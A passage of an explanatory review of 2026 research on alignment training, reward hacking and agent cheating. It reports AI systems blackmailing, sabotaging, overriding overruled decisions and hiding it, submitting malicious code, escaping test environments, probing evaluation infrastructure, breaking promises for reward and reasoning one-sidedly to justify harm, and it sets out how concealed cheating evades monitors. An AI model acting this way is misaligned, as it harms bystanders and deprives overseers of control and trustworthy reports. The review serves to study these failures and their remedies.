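One result from the 2025 test does not fit this account well. When Anthropic told Claude to decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting, Claude misbehaved less in the runs where it concluded it was in a test. If a model were playing out a story, it should misbehave at least as much when it recognises that the story is fiction. Perhaps a model can follow the pattern of a story without identifying it as one, while recognising a test prompts the behaviour it learned in safety training.

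### Training on near copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues tried to fix this by training on the missing situations. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas in which, as in the tests, an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts of the AI behaving well, as judged by another model, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. Averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

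That is a small improvement from 30 million tokens of almost exactly the right situation. One likely reason is that Sonnet 4 already behaved well in most runs, so it had little to learn from examples of typical good behaviour. Many of the responses also ignored the unethical option instead of explaining what was wrong with it. Such examples fit more than one rule, like the preference pairs about Australia's capital, so a model could learn to avoid sabotage in this kind of story without learning anything about sabotage in general.

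The researchers then added instructions to the prompts while generating the responses, and removed those instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception, and respect rules and human decisions. The resulting responses discussed the ethics of the situation before declining, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The result was similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so differences in dataset size didn't explain it.

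These explanations were part of the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's separate private reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that examples with reasons work better than examples without them, but not that the model makes decisions for the reasons it gives.

### The preference model outside chat

Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the training transcripts by their scores from the preference model, Anthropic's name for the reward model it uses in RLHF. This worked even worse than the filter that left misbehaviour at 15%. They believe the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poorly calibrated about what behaviour was appropriate in these situations.

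If Anthropic had added agent dilemmas to RLHF and let the existing preference model score them, it would probably have replaced a missing reward with an unreliable one. Reinforcement learning would then have optimised whatever the preference model overrated. Before training on these dilemmas, someone had to work out what a good response looked like and build a grader that could identify one.

The failed filter also distinguishes this case from the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. CoinRun's training reward would have scored the bad behaviour correctly in the new levels, but the training reward in this case probably could not have been relied on to do so.

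### Advice to people with dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, only the users faced dilemmas. They could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asked Claude for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wanted to let automated defences cut off more of the network without human approval, because attacks were moving faster than the staff could. Claude declined to pick a threshold alone. It asked what had caused an earlier automated shutdown that left 47,000 customers without power, and suggested automating only quick steps that were easy to reverse.

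| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near copies of the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, with ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More near copies, with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | similar | 19% |

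The advice data matched the largest set of near copies with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. To produce each conversation, Claude drafted and revised a dilemma, then answered it with instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without this rewrite, nearly all the benefit disappeared, as the last row shows, even though the conversations still had a user asking about a difficult choice and an assistant trying to answer ethically.

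The advice data also did better beyond the three tests. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment audit, which covers a wider range of behaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of near copies. Training on the near copies improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour on the audit. Developers who train this way can no longer rely on the tests as a warning sign, even though most of the misbehaviour remains.

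Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included the near copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the near copies. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only supporting evidence.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

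If the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when alignment training leaves a gap, changing what it learned should help too. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training models on AI-written documents the same way models learn from ordinary text. Some documents were blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution. Others were stories, mostly unrelated to blackmail, about AIs that behaved well. Each model then received ordinary chat training.

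Training on a large mixture of such documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% is higher than the 22% in the table because it comes from the blackmail test alone and from models with only a little generic chat training. The models that recalled the constitution's contents better also tended to blackmail less, although a model can learn to recite a constitution without following it.

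The model still did not fully absorb the new knowledge into its own character. It answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think, and they found the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5. This is further evidence that a model can learn how Claude behaves without always behaving that way itself.

The study also tested whether these gains survive reinforcement learning, which could erase them. The researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic training, and the other three were also trained on the constitution documents, two of them with extra high-quality chat data. All four then went through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The versions that started better stayed better, and all of them continued to improve.

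A simpler change made the training environments look more like agent work. The original environments contained a harmful request from a user and little else. The researchers left the request unchanged but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and a user was always present. Even so, models trained on a mix that included these environments improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests.

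The effect was small, and the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it isn't clear which mattered. One plausible explanation is that a model trained only on bare chat prompts can learn to be careful when the prompt looks like a chat. Including tools in otherwise ordinary training conversations makes the chat format a less reliable cue.

### An action the model called harmful when asked

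In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking ability of a later Claude model, Claude Mythos 5, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic normally adds were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, taking harmful actions that affected real people and organisations.

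UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed its misleading wording, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet access, or asked it about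 the situation.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the facts had no measurable effect on its behaviour when it continued the task. Even with all 16, it carried on with the attack or prepared for it in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it usually complied, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

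Other models showed the same inconsistency, though less strongly. Six of the seven models in the comparison often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the inconsistency was clear in just three models, all versions of Claude. Every run began partway through a plan that Mythos 5 had already made, so the experiment measured willingness to continue an attack more than willingness to start one.

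Mythos 5's justifications were also one-sided. It often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning. It could mislead anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, because a harmful action would come with an innocent explanation.

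### A gap in training or a reward for finishing

The inconsistency is roughly what we would expect if alignment training had worked in conversation but not carried over to long tasks. The model answers well when asked directly whether an attack is harmful, because the question resembles a chat, but little about the situation does when the model is forty steps into a difficult hacking exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues consider this explanation but also suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. In that case, the problem would be a faulty reward rather than a missing one. They had no access to the details of Mythos 5's training and describe their evidence as relatively indirect. Anthropic could help settle the question by running the same scenario on versions of the model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning on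 tasks. If the attacks became more common as reinforcement learning went on, a gap in alignment training couldn't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. GPT-5.5 never did, but its reasoning in those runs mostly concerned practical obstacles, so its 0% rate may reflect a lack of opportunity as much as restraint. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

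Later Claude models did much better, at 1% for Opus 5 and zero for Opus 5.5. They were also much more likely to mention that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the improvement comes from better alignment or better recognition of tests.

### How far the remedies reach

By December 2026, Anthropic's researchers gave a less encouraging account of alignment training than the one in May. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

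The two accounts are partly compatible. The near copies of the test are a good example of poor generalisation, and Kutasov and colleagues reported success only with certain kinds of data, after trying many variants. But they wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic had used these techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 came out in June, so its training very probably included the techniques, yet it attacked a stranger's software project in July. Whatever it had learned about ethical dilemmas did not carry over reliably to a long technical task.

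Other tests found failures in models that no longer resort to blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models in the role of an AI research assistant that objected to an experiment because it would remove some of a model's ability to describe its own internal states. After managers overruled the objection, Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, although it had scored zero on the earlier tests, and it told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

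A model that explains its ethical objections may still act on them without permission, so teaching it reasons does not settle how much authority it should take. GPT-5.5 intervened openly in 7 of 20 runs and DeepSeek V4 in 8, so the behaviour isn't specific to Anthropic's training. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures. With only 20 runs per model, the true rate for Opus 4.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

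Nearly all the evidence for the remedies comes from fictional situations. A model may behave better in them because it recognises a test, or worse because the story encourages dramatic behaviour. Real incidents show that the underlying problem also occurs outside fiction. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer after he rejected its code. Anthropic reviewed other incidents from its own cybersecurity testing and found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. But such incidents can't show whether training on advice or stories would have prevented them.

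OpenAI reported broad improvements after using reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction in realistic scenarios. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The improvement extended to subjects outside the training data and to separate alignment tests. The effects were much weaker on two other open models, perhaps because the training data were not good enough for them or because these newer models had less room to improve.

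These results also help with another limit of the Anthropic study, which relied mainly on supervised training because it was faster to repeat. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. But they did not test whether the gains last through the large and growing amount of reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks in a company's full training. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training environments reward cheating. Preventing that would require correcting the rewards.

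## Agents that pursue the score: cheating rates and reward-seeking in 2026

Developers train current agents with both human preferences and automatic graders, such as test suites. When an agent cheats, outsiders usually can't tell which part of its training encouraged the cheating, so tests of these agents are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

The extension is reasonable because both kinds of grader are proxies. Rogero (2026) describes user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. An agent that learns to satisfy its grader, whatever that grader is, could do so with either kind.

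### Cheating on ordinary tasks

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

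| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates among the 20 tested. Rates differ greatly among Google's models, so cheating depends on more than which company trained the model.

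In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files so that programmers don't have to compile the same code again. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Faisal describes the request only as freeing up space. A person would infer from the word "shared" that other teams' files need care, but a grader that measures free disk space would give the deletion full marks.

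An average over 25 scenarios can hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated in only one scenario would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs there, and 4% if it cheated in all of them. The two Claude models may therefore cheat occasionally on many tasks or almost always on one, which matters a lot to someone whose work resembles that task. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to average 62.8%, so a few unusual tasks can't explain its rate.

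Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the low rates more informative, because Anthropic's experiments showed that training on near copies of its blackmail test can easily improve the test result without improving much else. Developers can still write similar scenarios and train on them.

### Cheating on hacking tests

AISI published its own figures in July 2026 in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In each test, the model must hack a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The rules limit which systems the model may attack and how. AISI counts any action outside those limits as cheating if the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking the machine the model itself was running on, and probing the evaluation software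 for the answer.

Britain's safety institute found that all five frontier AI models it tested cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. The difference of about six runs between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance, but the difference of about 30 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview probably isn't.

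Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI thinks this is because how a model is trained, including its alignment training, matters more than capability alone.

The most striking case involved a test that had no legitimate solution because AISI had misconfigured it. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

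AISI used a language model to look for cheating in each run and treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. Asking the models was less reliable, since they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that broke the rules. Some models considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

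### Why the rates are not comparable

The 14% and 0.8% cheating rates for OpenAI's models come from tests too different to show a decline. Gray Swan set ordinary tasks, while AISI set hacking tasks, where a forbidden attack uses the same skills as a permitted one and may be only a command away. The two organisations also defined cheating differently and tested different generations of models.

Even within one study, the cheating rate depends on whether it is measured as a share of passes or of all runs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited each run. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of runs on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating therefore accounted for 37.1% of passes but only about 15% of all runs. Neither figure includes failed attempts to cheat, which AISI counts.

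The measured cheating rate also depends on how thorough the audit is. Kouremetis cites two earlier audits of cheating on hacking tasks. One found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark, and the other found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Those audits covered different models and runs, so better detection may explain only part of the difference.

Instructions can change the cheating rate more than the choice of model does. When Kouremetis told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the study's measure of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure. Four models cheated more under the stricter instructions, but each model tried each task only once per set of instructions, so chance could explain some of those increases.

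In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers gave seven models coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Two Claude models followed the specification. The other five pursued the measured goal, passing the test, and cheated in 88% of the relevant runs, often justifying this by calling the tests "the source of truth". When the researchers added one sentence stating which instruction had priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in all but one of those runs the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

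The sentence probably worked so well because it gave the agent an acceptable way to finish and the conflict was over which instruction to follow. Kouremetis's models already had information about what they were supposed to find, and often couldn't find it without breaking the rules. A cheating rate on ambiguous tasks may therefore measure partly how a model resolves ambiguity and partly how readily it breaks rules to succeed.

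Whether a model intended to cheat hardly matters to someone running a test. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that a solution the evaluator didn't intend makes a measurement invalid either way. But developers who want to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere need to know why it cheated, or why it didn't.

### Cheating without reward-seeking, and the reverse

Reward-seeking concerns how a model chooses its behaviour, while reward hacking concerns only the result. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, shows with examples that each can occur without the other.

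| | Earns reward in an unintended way | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on beliefs about the grader | Hard-codes the answers to a test because it expects a higher reward | Could hard-code the answers, but expects a grader to notice and so solves the problem |
| Doesn't consider the grader | The boat circling in the lagoon | Solves the problem without thinking about reward |

Language models can also cheat from habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always tells the testing software to skip difficult tests, without reasoning about how its reward is assigned.

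A cheating rate measures only how often behaviour falls in the first column. Both kinds of model in the second column would score 0%, but one of them might start cheating as soon as it decided nobody would notice. A low rate shows that an agent behaved well under test conditions, but it gives little information about which row the agent belongs in.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tried to tell the rows apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes with that belief.

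The researchers used synthetic document finetuning to give the model the belief. They trained it on AI-written news articles, academic papers and textbooks in which the claim was true, as if these were ordinary text. Stating the belief in the prompt would be simpler but unreliable, because a capable model may recognise an odd claim about grading as part of a test, ignore it, and do whatever it thinks the real evaluator wants.

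The first tests involved style choices unrelated to safety, such as whether to write Python code with for-loops or with list comprehensions, a more compact way to build a list. A model that learns that its grader rewards comprehensions might start using them to earn a higher score. But it might also use them because it infers that users like them, or because the documents mentioned them so often.

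To separate these explanations, the researchers trained two copies of the model. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a feature f and another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents reverse both preferences. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second copy

A simple additive model shows why this works. Suppose the model would use f at a rate b after reading about it, whoever prefers it. The grader's preference moves the rate by g in the preferred direction, and the other party's preference moves it by d. The first copy then uses f at a rate of b + g − d, and the second at b − g + d. Subtracting gives

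grader gap = 2(g − d)

The model's habits and the effect of merely mentioning f are both in b, so they cancel, and the gap measures the grader's influence relative to the other party's. A gap of zero therefore doesn't prove that the grader has no influence on the model, because both parties could influence it equally.

The researchers applied the method to several checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a run in the development of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. This run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents set the user, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little, so reinforcement learning had not simply made the model more obedient to any authority it read about.

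### Promises that depend on the grader

The method also works for behaviour that matters more than coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports the results for two checkpoints.

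| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader's preference over the opposite preference of the company's leadership 87% of the time in one condition and 91% in the other. The earlier checkpoint did so 58% of the time on average, not far above the 50% expected if neither party had more influence. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

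These figures show how reward-seeking can mislead an evaluation. If both checkpoints believed their evaluator was grading honesty, the late one would break its promise 9% of the time and the earlier one 24%. Developers who compared the two on that test alone would think training had made the model more honest, although the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed about the evaluator.

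The late checkpoint's reasoning often made its choice explicit. In another example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and returned 4. But reading the reasoning isn't enough to measure the problem. According to overall figures from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, quoted in a comment on its LessWrong version, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

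### Testing the measure on models with known aims

Nobody knows how reward-seeking o3 was, so Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose training they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, to reward-hack. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less for Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to reward-hack less strongly.

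This check supports the measure but doesn't establish exactly what the measure captures. A model can learn particular hacks without learning to pursue its grader's approval, so a model trained to hack isn't necessarily a reward-seeker.

For a more direct test, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version strongly favoured the party it had learned to please. The results on broader coding tests were weaker. According to the LessWrong comment, the version trained to please users showed little preference for them over the grader on three of four tests, and sometimes slightly preferred the grader. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the extra training may have been too weak to reverse that.

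### What safety training might change

The o3 results come from checkpoints that no customer used. Safety training normally teaches a model to respect its developer's wishes, which should raise d in the formula and shrink the gap. The invented wishes were also strange, so a model may have good reason to doubt that OpenAI's leadership cares about quotation marks, while an automatic grader might plausibly reward any pattern.

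The released version of gpt-oss-120b had been through safety training, as the comment points out, and still had a gap of 33 points. This is some evidence against the idea that safety training removes the effect. But the gap concerns coding style, where following the grader does no harm, so it doesn't show that the model would break a promise for a reward.

Evidence on Anthropic's models is also mixed. Højmark and colleagues report that monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. According to system card passages quoted in the LessWrong discussion, Anthropic found that suppressing this awareness in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, with no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. If these models had behaved well mainly to please a grader, one might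 have expected them to behave worse once they stopped thinking about the grader.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the increase in reward-seeking seen in o3. This was one person's course project on one model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 finding, but it suggests that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The kind and amount of training may matter.

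People also disagree about what a reward-seeker wants. A comment on *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* suggests that o3 wants to solve "the task" in some coding contexts, where its idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. On this view, o3 would not tamper with the reward signal even if it could. The grader gap can't settle the question, since a model could follow the grader because it wants approval, because it treats the grader as the authority on what the task is, or because it hopes to avoid retraining. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses it to protect another goal.

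### How much a good score is worth

A calculation using the late checkpoint's figures shows how much reward-seeking can weaken a test. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or reward-seeking. Suppose also that an honest model keeps its promises 99% of the time, whatever the grader rewards, and that a reward-seeking model behaves like the late checkpoint.

When the reward-seeker believes the evaluator is grading honesty, it keeps its promise 91% of the time, so ten kept promises in a row raise the probability that the model is honest only from 50% to 70%. When it believes the evaluator rewards completion, it keeps its promise 13% of the time, so one kept promise raises that probability from 50% to 88%, and two raise it to 98%.

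Alignment tests are therefore much more informative when the model believes that misbehaviour would be rewarded. Stating this in the prompt may not be enough, since a capable model may recognise that the claim is false. Finetuning on synthetic documents is another way to instil the belief, but it requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have for the leading models. One of the researchers expects that fake documents may also stop working on more capable models, because those models would notice that the documents don't fit with what they already know.

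Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking during training, not only after release. If a model is already reward-seeking, punishing its bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader currently punishes. Its behaviour would improve, but its tendency to follow the grader would stay the same.

### When breaking a rule pays

Training can favour cheating even when a model doesn't reason about its grader. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that ordinary training incentives can explain why a model would do this despite apparently understanding its safety instructions.

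The analysis considers an agent that earns a reward for completing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects that it broke a safety rule. Training favours breaking the rule if that brings more reward on average, after penalties, than obeying it. In a simple version, let R be the reward for completion, F the penalty, and q the chance that the monitor detects a violation. Breaking the rule pays when

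(chance of completion if it breaks the rule − chance if it obeys) × R > q × F

Suppose the reward R for completing the task is 1, and breaking the rule raises the chance of completion from 30% to 80%. Breaking the rule then adds 0.5 to the expected reward, before any penalty. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 2.5 for obedience to yield the higher expected reward. If the agent learns to evade the monitor, lowering the chance of detection to 5%, the penalty has to exceed 10. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe in this way.

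This version assumes that the agent keeps its reward for completion even when the monitor catches it cheating. If detection cancels that reward, a penalty of 1.7 is enough in the first case. It also assumes that the monitor never punishes an obedient agent. False alarms weaken the deterrent, because only the difference between the two detection rates discourages cheating. The inequality shows which behaviour earns more on average, but not whether the agent will learn it.

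The incentive to disobey is strongest when an agent can't succeed by obeying, as in AISI's misconfigured test and the promise test. An agent that obeys then gets no reward for completion, so any violation with a decent chance of success is worthwhile even if it carries a considerable penalty.

Penalties can also change how an agent cheats. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) distinguishes overt cheating from concealed cheating, which a monitor detects less often. Suppose either kind gains the agent 0.5, and the monitor detects half of the overt cheating and 5% of the concealed. A penalty below 1 deters neither kind, one between 1 and 10 deters only overt cheating, and one above 10 deters both. If an agent that always cheated openly switched to always cheating in secret, the monitor would detect 90% fewer cases even though the agent cheated just as often.

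The same paper covers changing the task as well as punishing the agent. Developers can make test files read-only, score solutions on tests the agent never sees, and remove tasks that have no solution. They can also reward an agent for correctly reporting that it can't solve a task. In the earlier example with 20% detection, a penalty of 1 is too small to deter cheating. Adding a reward of 0.5 for an honest report of failure would give obedience a slightly higher expected reward than cheating, because the obedient agent fails 70% of the time and so gets another 0.35 on average. Developers then have to check enough of the reports, or the agent may learn to give up on tasks it could solve.

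Baum makes a similar argument about motivated reasoning, such as Mythos 5's one-sided case for believing that a real programmer was simulated. If conclusions that permit a violation lead to more reward, training reinforces the reasoning that leads to them, even if the grader never reads it.

### Obedience only in alignment training

Developers usually mix training on tasks with alignment training that rewards respect for safety rules. Baum argues that this may not be enough if the agent can tell the two apart, because it can learn to obey the rules in situations that look like alignment training and break them elsewhere.

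Compare an agent that always obeys with one that obeys only in alignment training, and let a be the share of episodes devoted to that training. Both earn the same there. On the other episodes, the conditional agent earns the difference between the two sides of the inequality. Its average advantage is

(1 − a) × (gain from breaking the rule − expected penalty)

If the gain exceeds the expected penalty, the advantage is positive for any a below 1. Adding alignment training reduces the advantage but never reverses it.

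The result changes if the agent can't tell alignment training from tasks. Suppose cheating on a task gains 0.5 and carries an expected penalty of 0.4, and 10% of episodes are alignment training, where a violation gains nothing and always brings a penalty of 2. An agent that can tell the two apart gains an average of 0.09 per episode by cheating only on tasks, while one that can't loses an average of 0.11 by cheating on both. Making alignment training look more like real work could therefore improve the incentives as well as fill gaps in chat-based training. Anthropic did this in a small way when it added tools to its chat environments.

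*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that training can penalize a violation only if someone notices it. The paper compares trained agents to drivers who slow down for a speed camera and speed up after it. In its example, an email agent negotiates a deal and must keep its client's messages confidential. Whenever someone would notice a leak, an agent that always keeps the messages confidential receives the same reward as one that leaks only when nobody will notice. If a secret leak is the only way to close the deal, the second agent earns more.

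They conclude that no test of behaviour can show that an agent would obey unobserved, because an agent that seems to think it is alone may have recognised the test. That is right about any single test but too pessimistic about experiments that change what the agent believes. Højmark and colleagues used this approach to learn that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on the grader, without having to see how it acted unobserved. Their method can be wrong, and a small gap between conditions wouldn't prove that a model is safe, but the method does provide evidence missing from an ordinary cheating rate.

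Baum and colleagues say their argument concerns what training selects for, not which agent a particular run produces. An agent may never try the violation that would have been rewarded, or it may carry a habit of honesty from one kind of episode to another. Supervised training on examples of good behaviour also assigns no penalty to violations, so the argument about penalties doesn't apply to it. How much these factors help is an empirical question. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could eventually replace some of this reasoning with data.

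Baum and colleagues recommend that, for rules no gain should override, developers make the forbidden action impossible instead of relying on the agent to refuse. AISI's secure infrastructure worked this way when a model tried to break in. But the method works only for violations that someone can specify in advance, and it can't remove actions that the task requires. For example, an agent that has to free up space in a shared cache needs permission to delete files.
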